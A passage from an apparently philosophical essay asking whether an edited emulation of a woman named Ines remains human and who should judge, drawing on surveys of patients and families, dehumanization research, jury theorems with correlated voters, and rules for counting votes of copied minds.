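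That weakens the comparison with precedent autonomy. Dworkin says that controlling one's own treatment during dementia is autonomy rather than paternalism only if both stages belong to the same life. Ines and B may have shared a past, but if both are running, they are now living separately. Ines is then deciding how another mind should live, rather than planning her own future, and she would need some further reason why that mind should obey her.

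### Instructions for an illness that comes back

Some people with bipolar disorder want their earlier wishes to bind them. A self-binding directive is an instruction a person gives while well, telling doctors to treat them during a future episode of severe illness even if they refuse at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder included in the analysis, 719 (77%) thought such directives were a good idea.

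The researchers then looked at the reasons 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) rejected them. Among those in favour, 411 (89%) said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. But 26 of the 65 who rejected the directives said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

These figures may overstate support. The response rate, including carers, was only 5.6%, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Many respondents were probably well when they answered, so the survey doesn't show how many would agree during an episode. One supporter said their views had been very different when doctors detained them.

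Even so, these respondents know more about the conflict than Ines does. Of the 565, 62% had been hospitalised for their mental health and 34% had been formally detained. Many could compare how they thought when ill with how they thought when well. The stored Ines remembers nothing of life as B, so she would have to predict what it is like.

The respondents were also planning for a person who would recover and have to live with whatever they did while ill. B's edit does not wear off, so no recovered Ines will later find that B has given up her weekends. If the original is already running, B's choice does not affect her weekends either. The survey gives some support to letting people write binding instructions for their own future episodes, but much less to letting one healthy mind write them for another that is awake at the same time.

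### Undoing the edit and asking

Technicians could restore B's old wishes, keep its memories of working, and ask it which life was better, rather than asking Ines to imagine B's life. The restored mind would be close to one of Mill's competent judges. If it preferred Ines's life, that might seem to settle the question.

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, the survey described earlier, former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, although both groups had lived with and without one. The survey gave no reason to think that the more recent change had improved their judgement.

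Poor memory is one possible explanation, but people do not always misremember as badly as the breast cancer survivors did. *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that people who had hip or knee replacements recalled their earlier health almost as they had originally reported it, with no statistically significant differences.

The former colostomy patients in the earlier survey may also have given lower ratings partly because they had never settled into life with a colostomy. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people with permanent and potentially reversible colostomies for six months, starting a week after surgery. As the researchers expected, people with permanent colostomies adapted better. People waiting for a reversal may have less reason to get used to their situation.

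Emulations would allow a cleaner comparison. Technicians could make two copies of B and restore the old wishes of only one. Before the restoration, both would have exactly the same history, so neither could have adapted better than the other. The technicians could also check each copy's memories against what B had said at the time. If the restored copy still preferred Ines's life and the other still preferred B's, bad memory and different experiences could no longer explain the disagreement. The copies would be applying different standards, which the technicians had determined by choosing which copy to restore.

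The restored copy's general verdict is therefore less useful than it looks. Someone who has just regained a strong wish for friends will probably prefer a life with friends, whether or not B's life was good. It would be more surprising, and more informative, if the restored copy missed being completely absorbed in its work. It might also remember something B never mentioned, such as a dull unease on quiet afternoons that B had no word for. That would be new evidence about B's life, and accepting it would not require deciding whose standards were right.

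This test would also raise ethical problems. B might refuse to be restored, and overriding the refusal would repeat the employer's original wrong. Restoring a copy would leave B unchanged, but it would create another mind, one that now wanted friends and remembered years of having none. Whoever ran the test would have to decide what they owed that mind afterwards.

### Twenty small edits

The answer is less clear if the technicians replace the one large edit with a series of small ones and ask permission before each. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with "Murder-Gandhi" in *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that removes 1% of his reluctance to murder. He might accept, since the remaining 99% would still be plenty. But if each version of Gandhi is comfortable losing another 5%, the 95% version agrees to become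 the 90% version, and so on, until Gandhi is killing people in the streets.

Suppose Ines is similarly willing to lose a little of her commitment to her friends in return for better pay. Each edit keeps 95% of whatever commitment remains, and each version approves the next edit. After *n* edits, the fraction left is 0.95ⁿ:

| Edits | Share of Ines's original commitment left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
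| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 36% |

If each edit instead removed five percentage points of the *original* commitment, as in Gandhi's case, nothing would be left after twenty.

Nobody edited any of these versions against its will, but Ines agreed only to the first step. She might have refused to go straight from 100% to 36%. So when the twentieth version and Ines disagree, it matters whom we call the original. Technicians made the twentieth version from the nineteenth, with its approval, but the last unedited mind was Ines, who may be horrified. Parfit distinguishes direct psychological connections, which weaken with distance, from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of them. The chain from Ines to the twentieth version is intact, though the direct connection between them may be weak.

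Agar says that a gradual change can still be worth resisting, and gives dementia as an example. Slow decline is less frightening than sudden decline, but people have good reason to prevent both. But ordinary lives also change through many small steps. A student who would have hated the thought of becoming a tax lawyer may become one after thirty years of reasonable decisions, and we don't usually give the student a veto. The student learns things along the way, though, whereas Ines's edits reduce her attachment to her friends without teaching her anything about them.

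Alexander's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance, while one still cares about it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the original version of the post, he applies this to playing a computer game late at night. Ten more minutes always seem harmless, so he does better to decide early in the evening to stop at midnight. Ines could set a limit of 80% before the first edit. That would allow four edits, which leave 81%, but not a fifth. She would need someone else to enforce the limit, because the fourth version might think one more edit was reasonable.

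Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, argues instead that humanity could safely reach radical enhancement through many moderate steps spread over generations. Each person would change only moderately from their own starting point, measured at age two or later. Some enhancements would come before birth or in early childhood, so later generations would start from a higher level and nobody would have to live through the whole change.

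For a single emulation, measuring from the starting point would work much like Ines's limit. But a firm could copy the fourth version, call the copy a new individual, and start measuring again. Unlike Brennan's newborns, who have no earlier commitments to lose, the copy would remember Ines's friends. Unless the rule counted changes made before copying, the firm could reach the twentieth version and still claim that it had not changed any individual very much.

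### The original's own interests

Even if Ines's values are independent of the edit, she could still gain a great deal from the verdict. A similar problem appears in Beck's objection to Parfit, where the young Russian is generous with land that his older self would otherwise own. An original could be equally high-minded about B's future because B would bear the consequences.

The stored Ines is in an especially awkward position if the firm has promised to shut B down and run her instead should she find that B is no longer human. She might honestly believe that B has lost everything important, but she would know that saying so would bring her back. Her opinion would be easier to trust if the firm had already guaranteed that both could run.

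An original could also profit from keeping B as it is. If Ines had sold the firm a licence to copy her and received a share of each copy's earnings, she would have a reason to call B content and leave it at work. If she owned the firm herself, she might say that B was not human to avoid paying it, even though B was made from her.

Or Ines might be looking for work. B has all her training and never wants a day off, so her former clients could hire B for less. She might then ask a court to ban B's edit or restore its wish to rest. Her argument about what B had lost could be entirely correct, and the court could check much of it against the record of the edit. But the court would also have to consider that she would benefit from winning, because B would be easier to compete with if it took time off.

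## How well would biological humans judge?

The stored Ines knows a great deal about her own values, but she has no special expertise in what is human. Biological humans seem better qualified. They are human in every sense of the word, while people could dispute whether any emulation, including Ines, is human. Parents, advertisers and governments influence what biological humans think, but no technician has edited their brains to give them an opinion about Version B.

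Biological humans also have some authority over the word "human", because words mean roughly what their speakers use them to mean, and so far all the speakers have been biological humans. If nearly all of them refused to call B human, B could hardly insist that they had misunderstood their own language. But speakers can be wrong about particular cases. English speakers once called whales fish, and they stopped partly because they learned more about whales. An emulation of Ines would also be an English speaker, with a lifetime's practice using the word "human".

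No edited emulation exists, so the evidence on how reliably people would judge one comes from judgements they already make about changed minds, unfamiliar lives and other groups.

### When relatives no longer recognise a patient

Some families live with someone whose mind disease has changed. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 volunteers, mostly patients' spouses or partners, through online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

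| Disease | Respondents | "Same person underneath" (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | Harm to daily functioning (higher = worse, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 3.92 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 3.81 |
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 4.05 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally but had very different effects on whether patients still seemed like themselves. To find out why, the researchers asked how much each patient had changed on 64 traits. They compared the 15 traits most connected with morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the 15 least connected, such as humour, creativity and sociability. Moral change was by far the best predictor of feeling that the patient was no longer the same person (standardised coefficient 0.73). Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits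 had no measurable effect.

The respondents rated the patient's traits and identity in the same questionnaire, so a woman who already felt that her husband had become a stranger might have remembered him as more honest than he had been. The respondents were also volunteers from support groups, and 85% of them were women.

If people judged Version B the same way, its lost wish for company might count for little, because sociability was one of the traits that hardly mattered. Ines's husband might think B was still more or less Ines as long as it was honest and kind. But Strohminger and Nichols counted apathy and reduced empathy among the moral symptoms of frontotemporal dementia, and B's indifference to its old friends could look like both. In any case, the respondents were judging whether the patient was the same person, and someone who says her husband has become a stranger still thinks he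 is a human being.

### A kinder and more obedient Ines

Most of the changes these families saw were for the worse. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether it matters if a change is for the better or the worse. Gage was an American railway worker who in 1848 survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. According to the usual story, he became so much crueller that his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

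Tobia gave each of 140 people one of two invented versions of the story. In one, a kind man who enjoys helping people becomes a cruel man who enjoys harming them. In the other, the cruel man becomes kind. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (he was the same person despite the changes) to 7 (the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind. Both averages are on the "same person" side of the midpoint, and the gap between them is small compared with the differences between individual participants.

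A second experiment, with 140 participants, used Parfit's example of the young Russian. The average was 3.63 when the Russian lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he started as an anti-socialist and came to favour giving his land to the peasants. A follow-up paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, reports an experiment suggesting that the direction of a change also affects people's ethical judgements about neuroscience.

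Tobia leaves open how to interpret this. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, people's reactions to these stories are partly mistaken. People may also be exaggerating, as they do when they say "I am not myself today". If direction matters, identity is partly a moral notion.

Suppose the firm now makes Version D, which is more patient, generous and compassionate than Ines but does whatever its employer tells it to do. Human judges would probably like it. The moral traits in Strohminger and Nichols's study include loyalty, duty, gratitude, humility and obedience, so people answering a similar survey might rate much of D's servility as moral improvement. D might then seem more like Ines than would a version that had become rude and selfish but could still refuse an order. Thomas Hill would object that D cares too little about its own rights, but a customer whom D served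 well might never notice.

Neither study tested servility, and people might well see D's obedience as a change for the worse, especially if they remembered Ines arguing with her boss. Their verdict could depend on which change they noticed first. An employer could exploit this by making a servile mind charming before anyone met it, without editing the judges. As a check, a court could show some judges only D's kindness and others only its obedience, then compare their verdicts.

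### Lives that look unbearable from outside

Human judges might also reject an emulation because they can't imagine bearing its life. Many outsiders would dread living with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. It leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, though they can often communicate by blinking or moving their eyes.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. Of these, 91 replied, and 65 answered enough questions for analysis. Patients rated their present wellbeing from +5, as good as the best period of their life before the syndrome, to −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever had. Forty-seven patients (72%) rated it zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and their median was +3. The median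 for the other 18 was −4. Because patients were comparing the present with their own past, the happy answers are harder to dismiss as a result of lowered standards.

Bruno and colleagues warn that most of the likely biases would make patients seem happier than they were. The unhappiest may not have replied. Those who skipped the wellbeing questions had more physical pain. Everyone belonged to an association, which suggests a stable condition and some social contact. Patients also needed helpers to fill in the questionnaire, and may not have wanted to complain in front of them. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, but this could be because unhappy patients died sooner. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, which makes their happiness harder to interpret.

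A smaller study followed 39 patients for six years. Nearly 75% of them reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*.

The French survey did not ask outsiders to guess the patients' answers. But *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) notes that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume, so apparently even people who know a patient well can misjudge it.

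This is a reason not to assume that an emulation must be miserable without a biological body, and it supports Barnes's complaint about people who dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. It is less relevant to the dispute over Version B. Locked-in syndrome leaves the mind intact, so a patient can still want to see friends and be glad when they visit. B's critics can accept that its days feel pleasant and still object that somebody removed its wish for anything else.

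### Rating other people's humanity

Some people will rate other groups as less than fully human when a survey gives them the option. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) showed Americans the well-known picture of an ape-like ancestor turning into an upright modern human, and asked them to rate how "evolved" the average member of various groups was on a slider from 0 to 100. The 172 people in the first analysis rated Europeans and Japanese people about as highly as Americans, but rated Arabs 10.6 points and Muslims 14.0 points lower than Americans.

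The instructions said that some people "seem highly evolved", which might have encouraged such answers. But another 96 people who saw no instructions gave almost identical ratings to Americans, Europeans and Muslims. Both sets of participants were online volunteers, so the figures may not hold for Americans in general. An average gap also does not show how many participants rated any group lower.

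In later studies, Kteily and colleagues found that this open form of dehumanization rose sharply after violent attacks, such as the Boston Marathon bombing, and strongly predicted support for torture and violent retaliation. A few attackers can't change the psychology of millions of other people, so at least some of these judgements were responses to anger or fear. If one emulation killed somebody, human judges might begin to see Version B as less human too, even though B hadn't changed.

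People can also dehumanize others by likening them to machines, denying that they have much warmth or emotion. Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Italians viewed Japanese people this way, and the view predicted less willingness to help Japanese earthquake victims. Emulations would be especially exposed to this prejudice because they really would run on machines. B is a difficult case because its lack of interest in friends is real. Judges would need the record of the edit to distinguish what B has lost from what they assume a computer lacks.

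### Attitudes to uploading

Studies of mind uploading ask mainly whether people approve of the procedure. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. In the basic story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's functioning to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. People who cared more about purity or were more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to condemn this. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death were more likely to approve. The pattern did not depend on whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

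Religious beliefs also matter. In a study of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* found the least approval of mind uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered. If people have souls that no scanner can copy, an emulation lacks something essential, and a believer is right to take that into account. Sexual disgust is much harder to defend as evidence about whether an emulation is human.

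Opinions are also changing. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed 128 people a website about two fictional uploaded characters. Most participants supported using technology to develop human abilities, but fewer liked the idea of living in a robot body, and living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option for an uploaded life. The researchers report that favourable views of uploading have become more common over the last few years. A jury chosen today might therefore judge the same mind differently from one chosen in ten years.

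Some people might at least care what happened to an emulation. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans about sentient AI once in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 participants in total. In 2021, they found a good deal of moral concern for the wellbeing of AI. That concern might extend to emulations, although people might care less about Version B if they knew what the technicians had removed.

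The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* expected the public to remain divided. Their median estimate was that 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after someone created the first one. They thought friendly, expressive behaviour and emotional attachment would persuade people. That would help the charming Version D more than a brusque Version B, regardless of what was going on inside either of them.

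### Testing for status quo bias

Some objections to editing may come only from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and most people in both groups declined to swap.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing intelligence, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to detect this bias. They would ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would also be bad to reduce it. Anyone who says yes should explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, they may be biased towards the status quo.

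Suppose a panel of biological humans objects to Version A's edit, which reduced Ines's fatigue. The panel presumably wouldn't want to make her *more* tired either, so it has to explain why her original level of fatigue was the right one. It might say that tiredness evolved to protect people from exhaustion and injury. That is a good reason not to tamper with a body's fatigue, but an emulation has no muscles to strain. A better objection is that the technicians might damage something else by mistake, though this objection would weaken as they gained experience.

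Bostrom and Ord add a second step, the double reversal test. Suppose a hardware fault is about to make the emulation of Ines more tired than she ever was, and the technicians use Version A's edit to cancel the effect. The panel would probably approve. A year later, someone repairs the fault. Unless the technicians undo the edit, Ines will now feel less tired than she did originally. If the panel sees no reason to undo the edit, it has no obvious objection to the lower fatigue, and its objection to the original edit looks like status quo bias.

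The reversal test is about whether a change is good, and it works less well for judging whether the result is human. "Human" partly describes how people usually are, so a large change in either direction can take a mind outside the human range. A mind that can never want company is unusual, but so is one that can't bear to be alone for ten seconds. A judge who says both seem less human is not necessarily biased, but would need a further argument to show that either mind is worse off.

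### The Shakespeare test

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel proposes a standard that the public could apply. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that keeping humanity human should be as central an aim as keeping it alive. He admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", so he suggests asking whether a future civilisation's life still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and whether its members can still appreciate that work.

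Shakespeare wrote about parents and children, lovers and enemies. Hoel thinks that if Shakespeare had nothing to say to a civilisation, it must have lost these relationships or changed them beyond recognition. Happiness would not make up for this. His example is *Brave New World*, whose drugged citizens are very happy but have no real human relationships. People who lived on other planets or had abolished disease could still pass Hoel's test.

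The test allows for a lot of change, and it measures what minds can understand rather than whether they are content. In *The Tempest*, the spirit Ariel serves the magician Prospero and reminds him of his promise to free Ariel. Ines would sympathise immediately. Version B could follow the plot and still wonder why Ariel would want to leave such a good position. A civilisation of Bostrom's drudges would have few friendships or love affairs for the plays to reflect, and would probably fail on both questions.

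The test is harder to use on a single mind. Babies can't appreciate Shakespeare, and plenty of adults don't, but all of them are human. Hoel's version avoids this problem by testing whole civilisations, so it can't settle B's case alone. B might also learn to write excellent essays about Ariel without caring about freedom. Hoel thinks an unconscious machine appreciates Shakespeare no more than a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" painted on it does. By his standard, judges would have to find out whether B was conscious before they could tell whether it had passed.

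A future can pass Hoel's test without being good. Hoel concedes that the human future he prefers may include racism, religious wars and even another holocaust. One reader replied on the same page that short-sightedness and favouritism towards one's own family are human too, and that we would be better off without them. Hoel defends keeping humanity as it is partly because he doubts that we can use our ethics to judge inhuman societies. That seems too strong. We could condemn a civilisation for torturing conscious beings whether or not it passed his test.

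### What the judges stand to gain

A finding that Version B is not human could save biological humans a lot of money. If B is human, it has a strong claim to wages, time off and the right to leave, none of which it would have if people regarded it as equipment. The savings would go to its employer, to clients who paid less for their accounts, and to people whose pension funds owned shares in the firm.

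Views about emulations that suit biological humans are already easy to find. The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing a future in which biological humans live in great prosperity while emulations do the work, asks on Econlib why "mere simulations" would be conscious. Hoel concludes in The Intrinsic Perspective that because uploaded brains may not be conscious, we owe them no moral consideration. Both writers may have good reasons to doubt that emulations are conscious, but the possibility that a mind feels nothing is a weak reason to treat it as if it certainly feels nothing.

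The temptation to deny that emulations are human could grow with time. Kteily and colleagues cite research in which people who saw another group as less human were less willing to accept responsibility for their own group's past wrongs. If emulations had worked without pay for twenty years, admitting they were human would mean admitting to twenty years of mistreatment, and perhaps owing them compensation.

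Some biological humans would instead have an interest in emulations being judged human. Participants in the study by Thornton and colleagues saw continued contact with loved ones as the main benefit of uploading. A widow who talked to an emulation of her husband every evening would want a court to call him human, and so would the company that charged her for the service. People who planned to upload themselves would also have a stake in how the law treated emulations.

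A legislature could reduce the judges' conflict of interest by guaranteeing B pay, free time and protection from deletion, whatever the court decided about its humanity. The judges would then have less to gain from either ruling. People could also agree on a standard before anyone builds an emulation and comes to depend on its work, but they would be setting that standard without having met the kind of mind they were judging.

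## Could a majority of emulations settle the question?

Unlike biological humans today, emulations might have met minds like Version B. They would also live as software, some might work beside B, and an employer could edit any of them next. Two familiar arguments for democracy favour letting a majority of emulations decide whether B is still human: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and many voters are often more reliable than one judge. But political theorists developed both arguments for voters who could not be copied.

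### Who has a right to a say?

The political scientist Robert Dahl held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) defends a more general version, the all-affected principle, which gives people some influence over any decision that relevantly affects them. Under this principle, Icelanders have no claim to a say in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but they do have one in which hair spray the teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer.

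By this principle, B has a stronger claim than most biological humans, because it has far more to lose from the ruling.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to earn a vote on it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but the selection committee owes them only fair consideration. Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people a government's decisions bind, because voting offers them some protection against domination. Copies of B would therefore have a good claim to help make the general laws they live under. Their claim to rule on their own case is weaker, because in that role they are more like the job candidates.

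### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument from reliability goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. It covers a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, set out its two conditions:

1. Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and *p* is greater than one half.
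2. Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

If both hold, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows, approaching 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, that probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
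|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann report the objection that many political choices have no correct answer because they concern values. Voters could be right or wrong about whether B would still enjoy an evening with a friend. But if no fact settles where the line between a human psychology and an inhuman one falls, and somebody has to draw it, a large majority is no more likely than a small one to draw it "correctly". The case for a vote on that question would then have to rest on the voters' right to decide.

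### Copies are not independent voters

Anything that influences several voters at once can break independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention shared evidence, such as a witness the whole jury hears, and even a hot courtroom. Copies of B have much more in common than jurors do, since they share Ines's memories and the same edit. Two copies that started from the same file and received exactly the same information might always vote alike. Copies that had lived apart for years would presumably disagree more often.

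A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*.

| Voters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
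| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies carry about as much information as two independent voters.

Nobody knows what *r* would be for emulations, but researchers have measured it for AI models, which people already copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 language models to estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly. Two answers from the same model had errors correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Combining thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. When the copies debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. Copies of B might also talk until they agreed without getting closer to the truth.

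Using different models helped only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters on a language task. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Emulations of different people might do better, since people grow up with different experiences, whereas language models learn from much of the same text.

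The effective number is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that electorates with the same correlation between voters can have very different accuracy. Suppose each copy of B is right on 60% of a long list of factual questions, and *r* is 0.5. The copies might all repeat a single opinion on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest. The majority of a very large number of copies would then be right on 80% of the list. Alternatively, the edit might leave B's judgement perfect on three questions in seven, but give each copy only a 30% chance of being right on the other four. Each copy would still average 60% and *r* would still be 0.5, but the majority would be right on only 43% of the list, which is worse than a single copy.

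### When more voters make the answer worse

The majority does so badly in the second case because an edit has made the voters more likely to be wrong than right on most of the questions. Condorcet's result is then reversed, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, as the right-hand column of the first table shows. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that such a majority is right, e^(−2*n*(½ − *p*)²). For 1,001 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time, the limit is about two in a billion.

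Independence makes the majority less likely to be right here. If all 1,001 copies always voted alike, the majority would be right 40% of the time, as a single copy would. If the copies worked in different cities and formed their opinions separately, their individual mistakes would tend to cancel out, but the mistake that the employer's edit gave them all would remain.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who learn they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. But to do that, B would have to distrust exactly the feelings that the technicians made strongest. An official could reverse B's votes instead, but anyone who knew that B was usually wrong about these questions would probably have better evidence than the vote.

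Adding different kinds of voters may work better. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes research by Ladha showing that a majority can become more accurate if groups tend to err in opposite directions, even when some voters are poorly informed. Copies of B might underestimate what they had lost, while unedited emulations might overestimate it. A mixed electorate could be more reliable than either group alone, as long as neither greatly outnumbered the other.

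### Choosing the voters by choosing whom to copy

An employer could also shape the electorate without editing anyone. The economist Robin Hanson expects the first emulations to come from a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, chosen mostly for their productivity. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, he imagines each person as the source of a clan with billions or even trillions of members. If one clan had more than half the votes and its members agreed, one person's outlook would decide every election.

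In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson also says that most emulations would be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. If these copies could vote, the electoral roll could change by the hour, and a firm that copied workers for a large contract on polling day might add thousands of voters.

Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why firms with so much choice wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people. A month later, he noted there that humans would at first control both which brains they copied and the circumstances the copies woke up in. Suppose firms copied only people who never much cared for holidays. Those emulations could be unedited, intelligent and honest, and still see little wrong with B's life. People who did object might also ask for evenings off, and competition would then leave fewer copies of them, as in Bostrom's "All work and no fun".

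Selection can make votes more correlated as well as less representative. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour groups of copies that share values and would sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale.

### If voters can be mass-produced

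In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that ordinary democratic principles would give political control to digital minds if they became a large majority. That majority could then rewrite property law and decide who received public money. An equal basic income might have to fall below what a biological human needs to survive, because there would be so many recipients and a digital mind could live on much less.

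Reserving the vote for biological humans would prevent this, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They think people may owe different things to minds very unlike their own, but that this doesn't justify excluding emulations, whose minds are so similar to ours. One of their principles is that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A perfect emulation of Ines would therefore have the same status as the biological Ines. The principle doesn't settle B's status, because B no longer functions as Ines did.

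They also suggest asking what rules we would accept for ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit the number. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to keep the candidate who could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning. Anyone who made copies might have to share their own vote with them.

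Humans might be tempted to mass-produce friendly voters themselves. Shulman and Bostrom discuss creating a majority of contented digital minds that want to protect human rights and property, and ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds to consent. Such voters might support a better cause than B's employer does, but their support would still be engineered.

### Who votes on who may vote?

Someone has to choose the voters, just as someone has to appoint a judge. Calling for "a majority of emulations" already assumes that B's copies count as emulations for this purpose and that biological humans do not get a vote.

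Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Dahl complained that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected it. Arrhenius illustrates it with Northern Ireland, where a unionist might want the whole United Kingdom to vote on the border and an Irish nationalist would reject that electorate as arbitrary, though both could be sincere democrats. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot solve the problem, because a group has to exist before it can vote. He thought that letting everyone affected take part does not help, since somebody must first decide who is affected, and a vote on that would need voters too.

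Arrhenius replies that we don't need a vote to find out who is affected. We can work it out from people's interests and what a decision would do to them, just as a utilitarian doesn't need a vote to define happiness. This helps B, because a mind can have interests without being human. If B has feelings or plans that a ruling could damage, it is affected whatever the ruling is.

But the same reasoning may let in many others, including B's human competitors and perhaps the stored Ines. The all-subjected principle might not make the electorate much smaller. Miller reports Robert Goodin's point that states already apply some laws, such as those against terrorism, to people anywhere in the world, although Miller doubts that this is the kind of subjection that entitles someone to vote.

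Arrhenius also notes that people who value democracy for its accuracy may prefer to choose voters by competence. Officials could test voters on easier cases, such as Version A or the rented arithmetic modules in Bostrom's first scenario. But whoever wrote the test would have to know the right answers, and an employer could edit its workers to pass.

### Four ways to count copies

Suppose 10,000 copies of B, all run by one employer, and 1,000 unedited emulations, each of a different person, vote on whether B is human. All the copies vote yes, as do 300 of the unedited emulations, while the other 700 vote no. The majority says B is human if each copy gets a vote, but not if the copies share a single vote.

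| Rule | Votes for "human" | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each running mind | 10,300 | 700 | Human |
| One vote shared among all copies of a person | 301 | 700 | Not human |
| One vote for each lineage | 301 | 700 | Not human |
| Edited and unedited minds vote separately, and both must agree | 10,000 edited, 300 unedited | 0 edited, 700 unedited | Not human |
| Constitutional limits on what a vote can change | Depends on the voting rule | Depends on the voting rule | Either, but B keeps its basic protections |

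A blog post called *3. Uploading* proposes the shared vote, in which a person's copies and the biological original, if still alive, divide one vote between them. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves, but a rival could reduce Ines's share by copying her without permission. If the rival made 99 copies, she would have a hundredth of a vote.

In voting by lineage, all the copies of a person vote among themselves, and the winning side casts the lineage's single vote. When copies disagree, the result can differ from sharing, in which they divide that vote among themselves. Suppose two lineages each favour a proposal by 51% to 49%, while a third opposes it by 90% to 10%. The proposal wins two to one by lineage but gets only 37% support under sharing.

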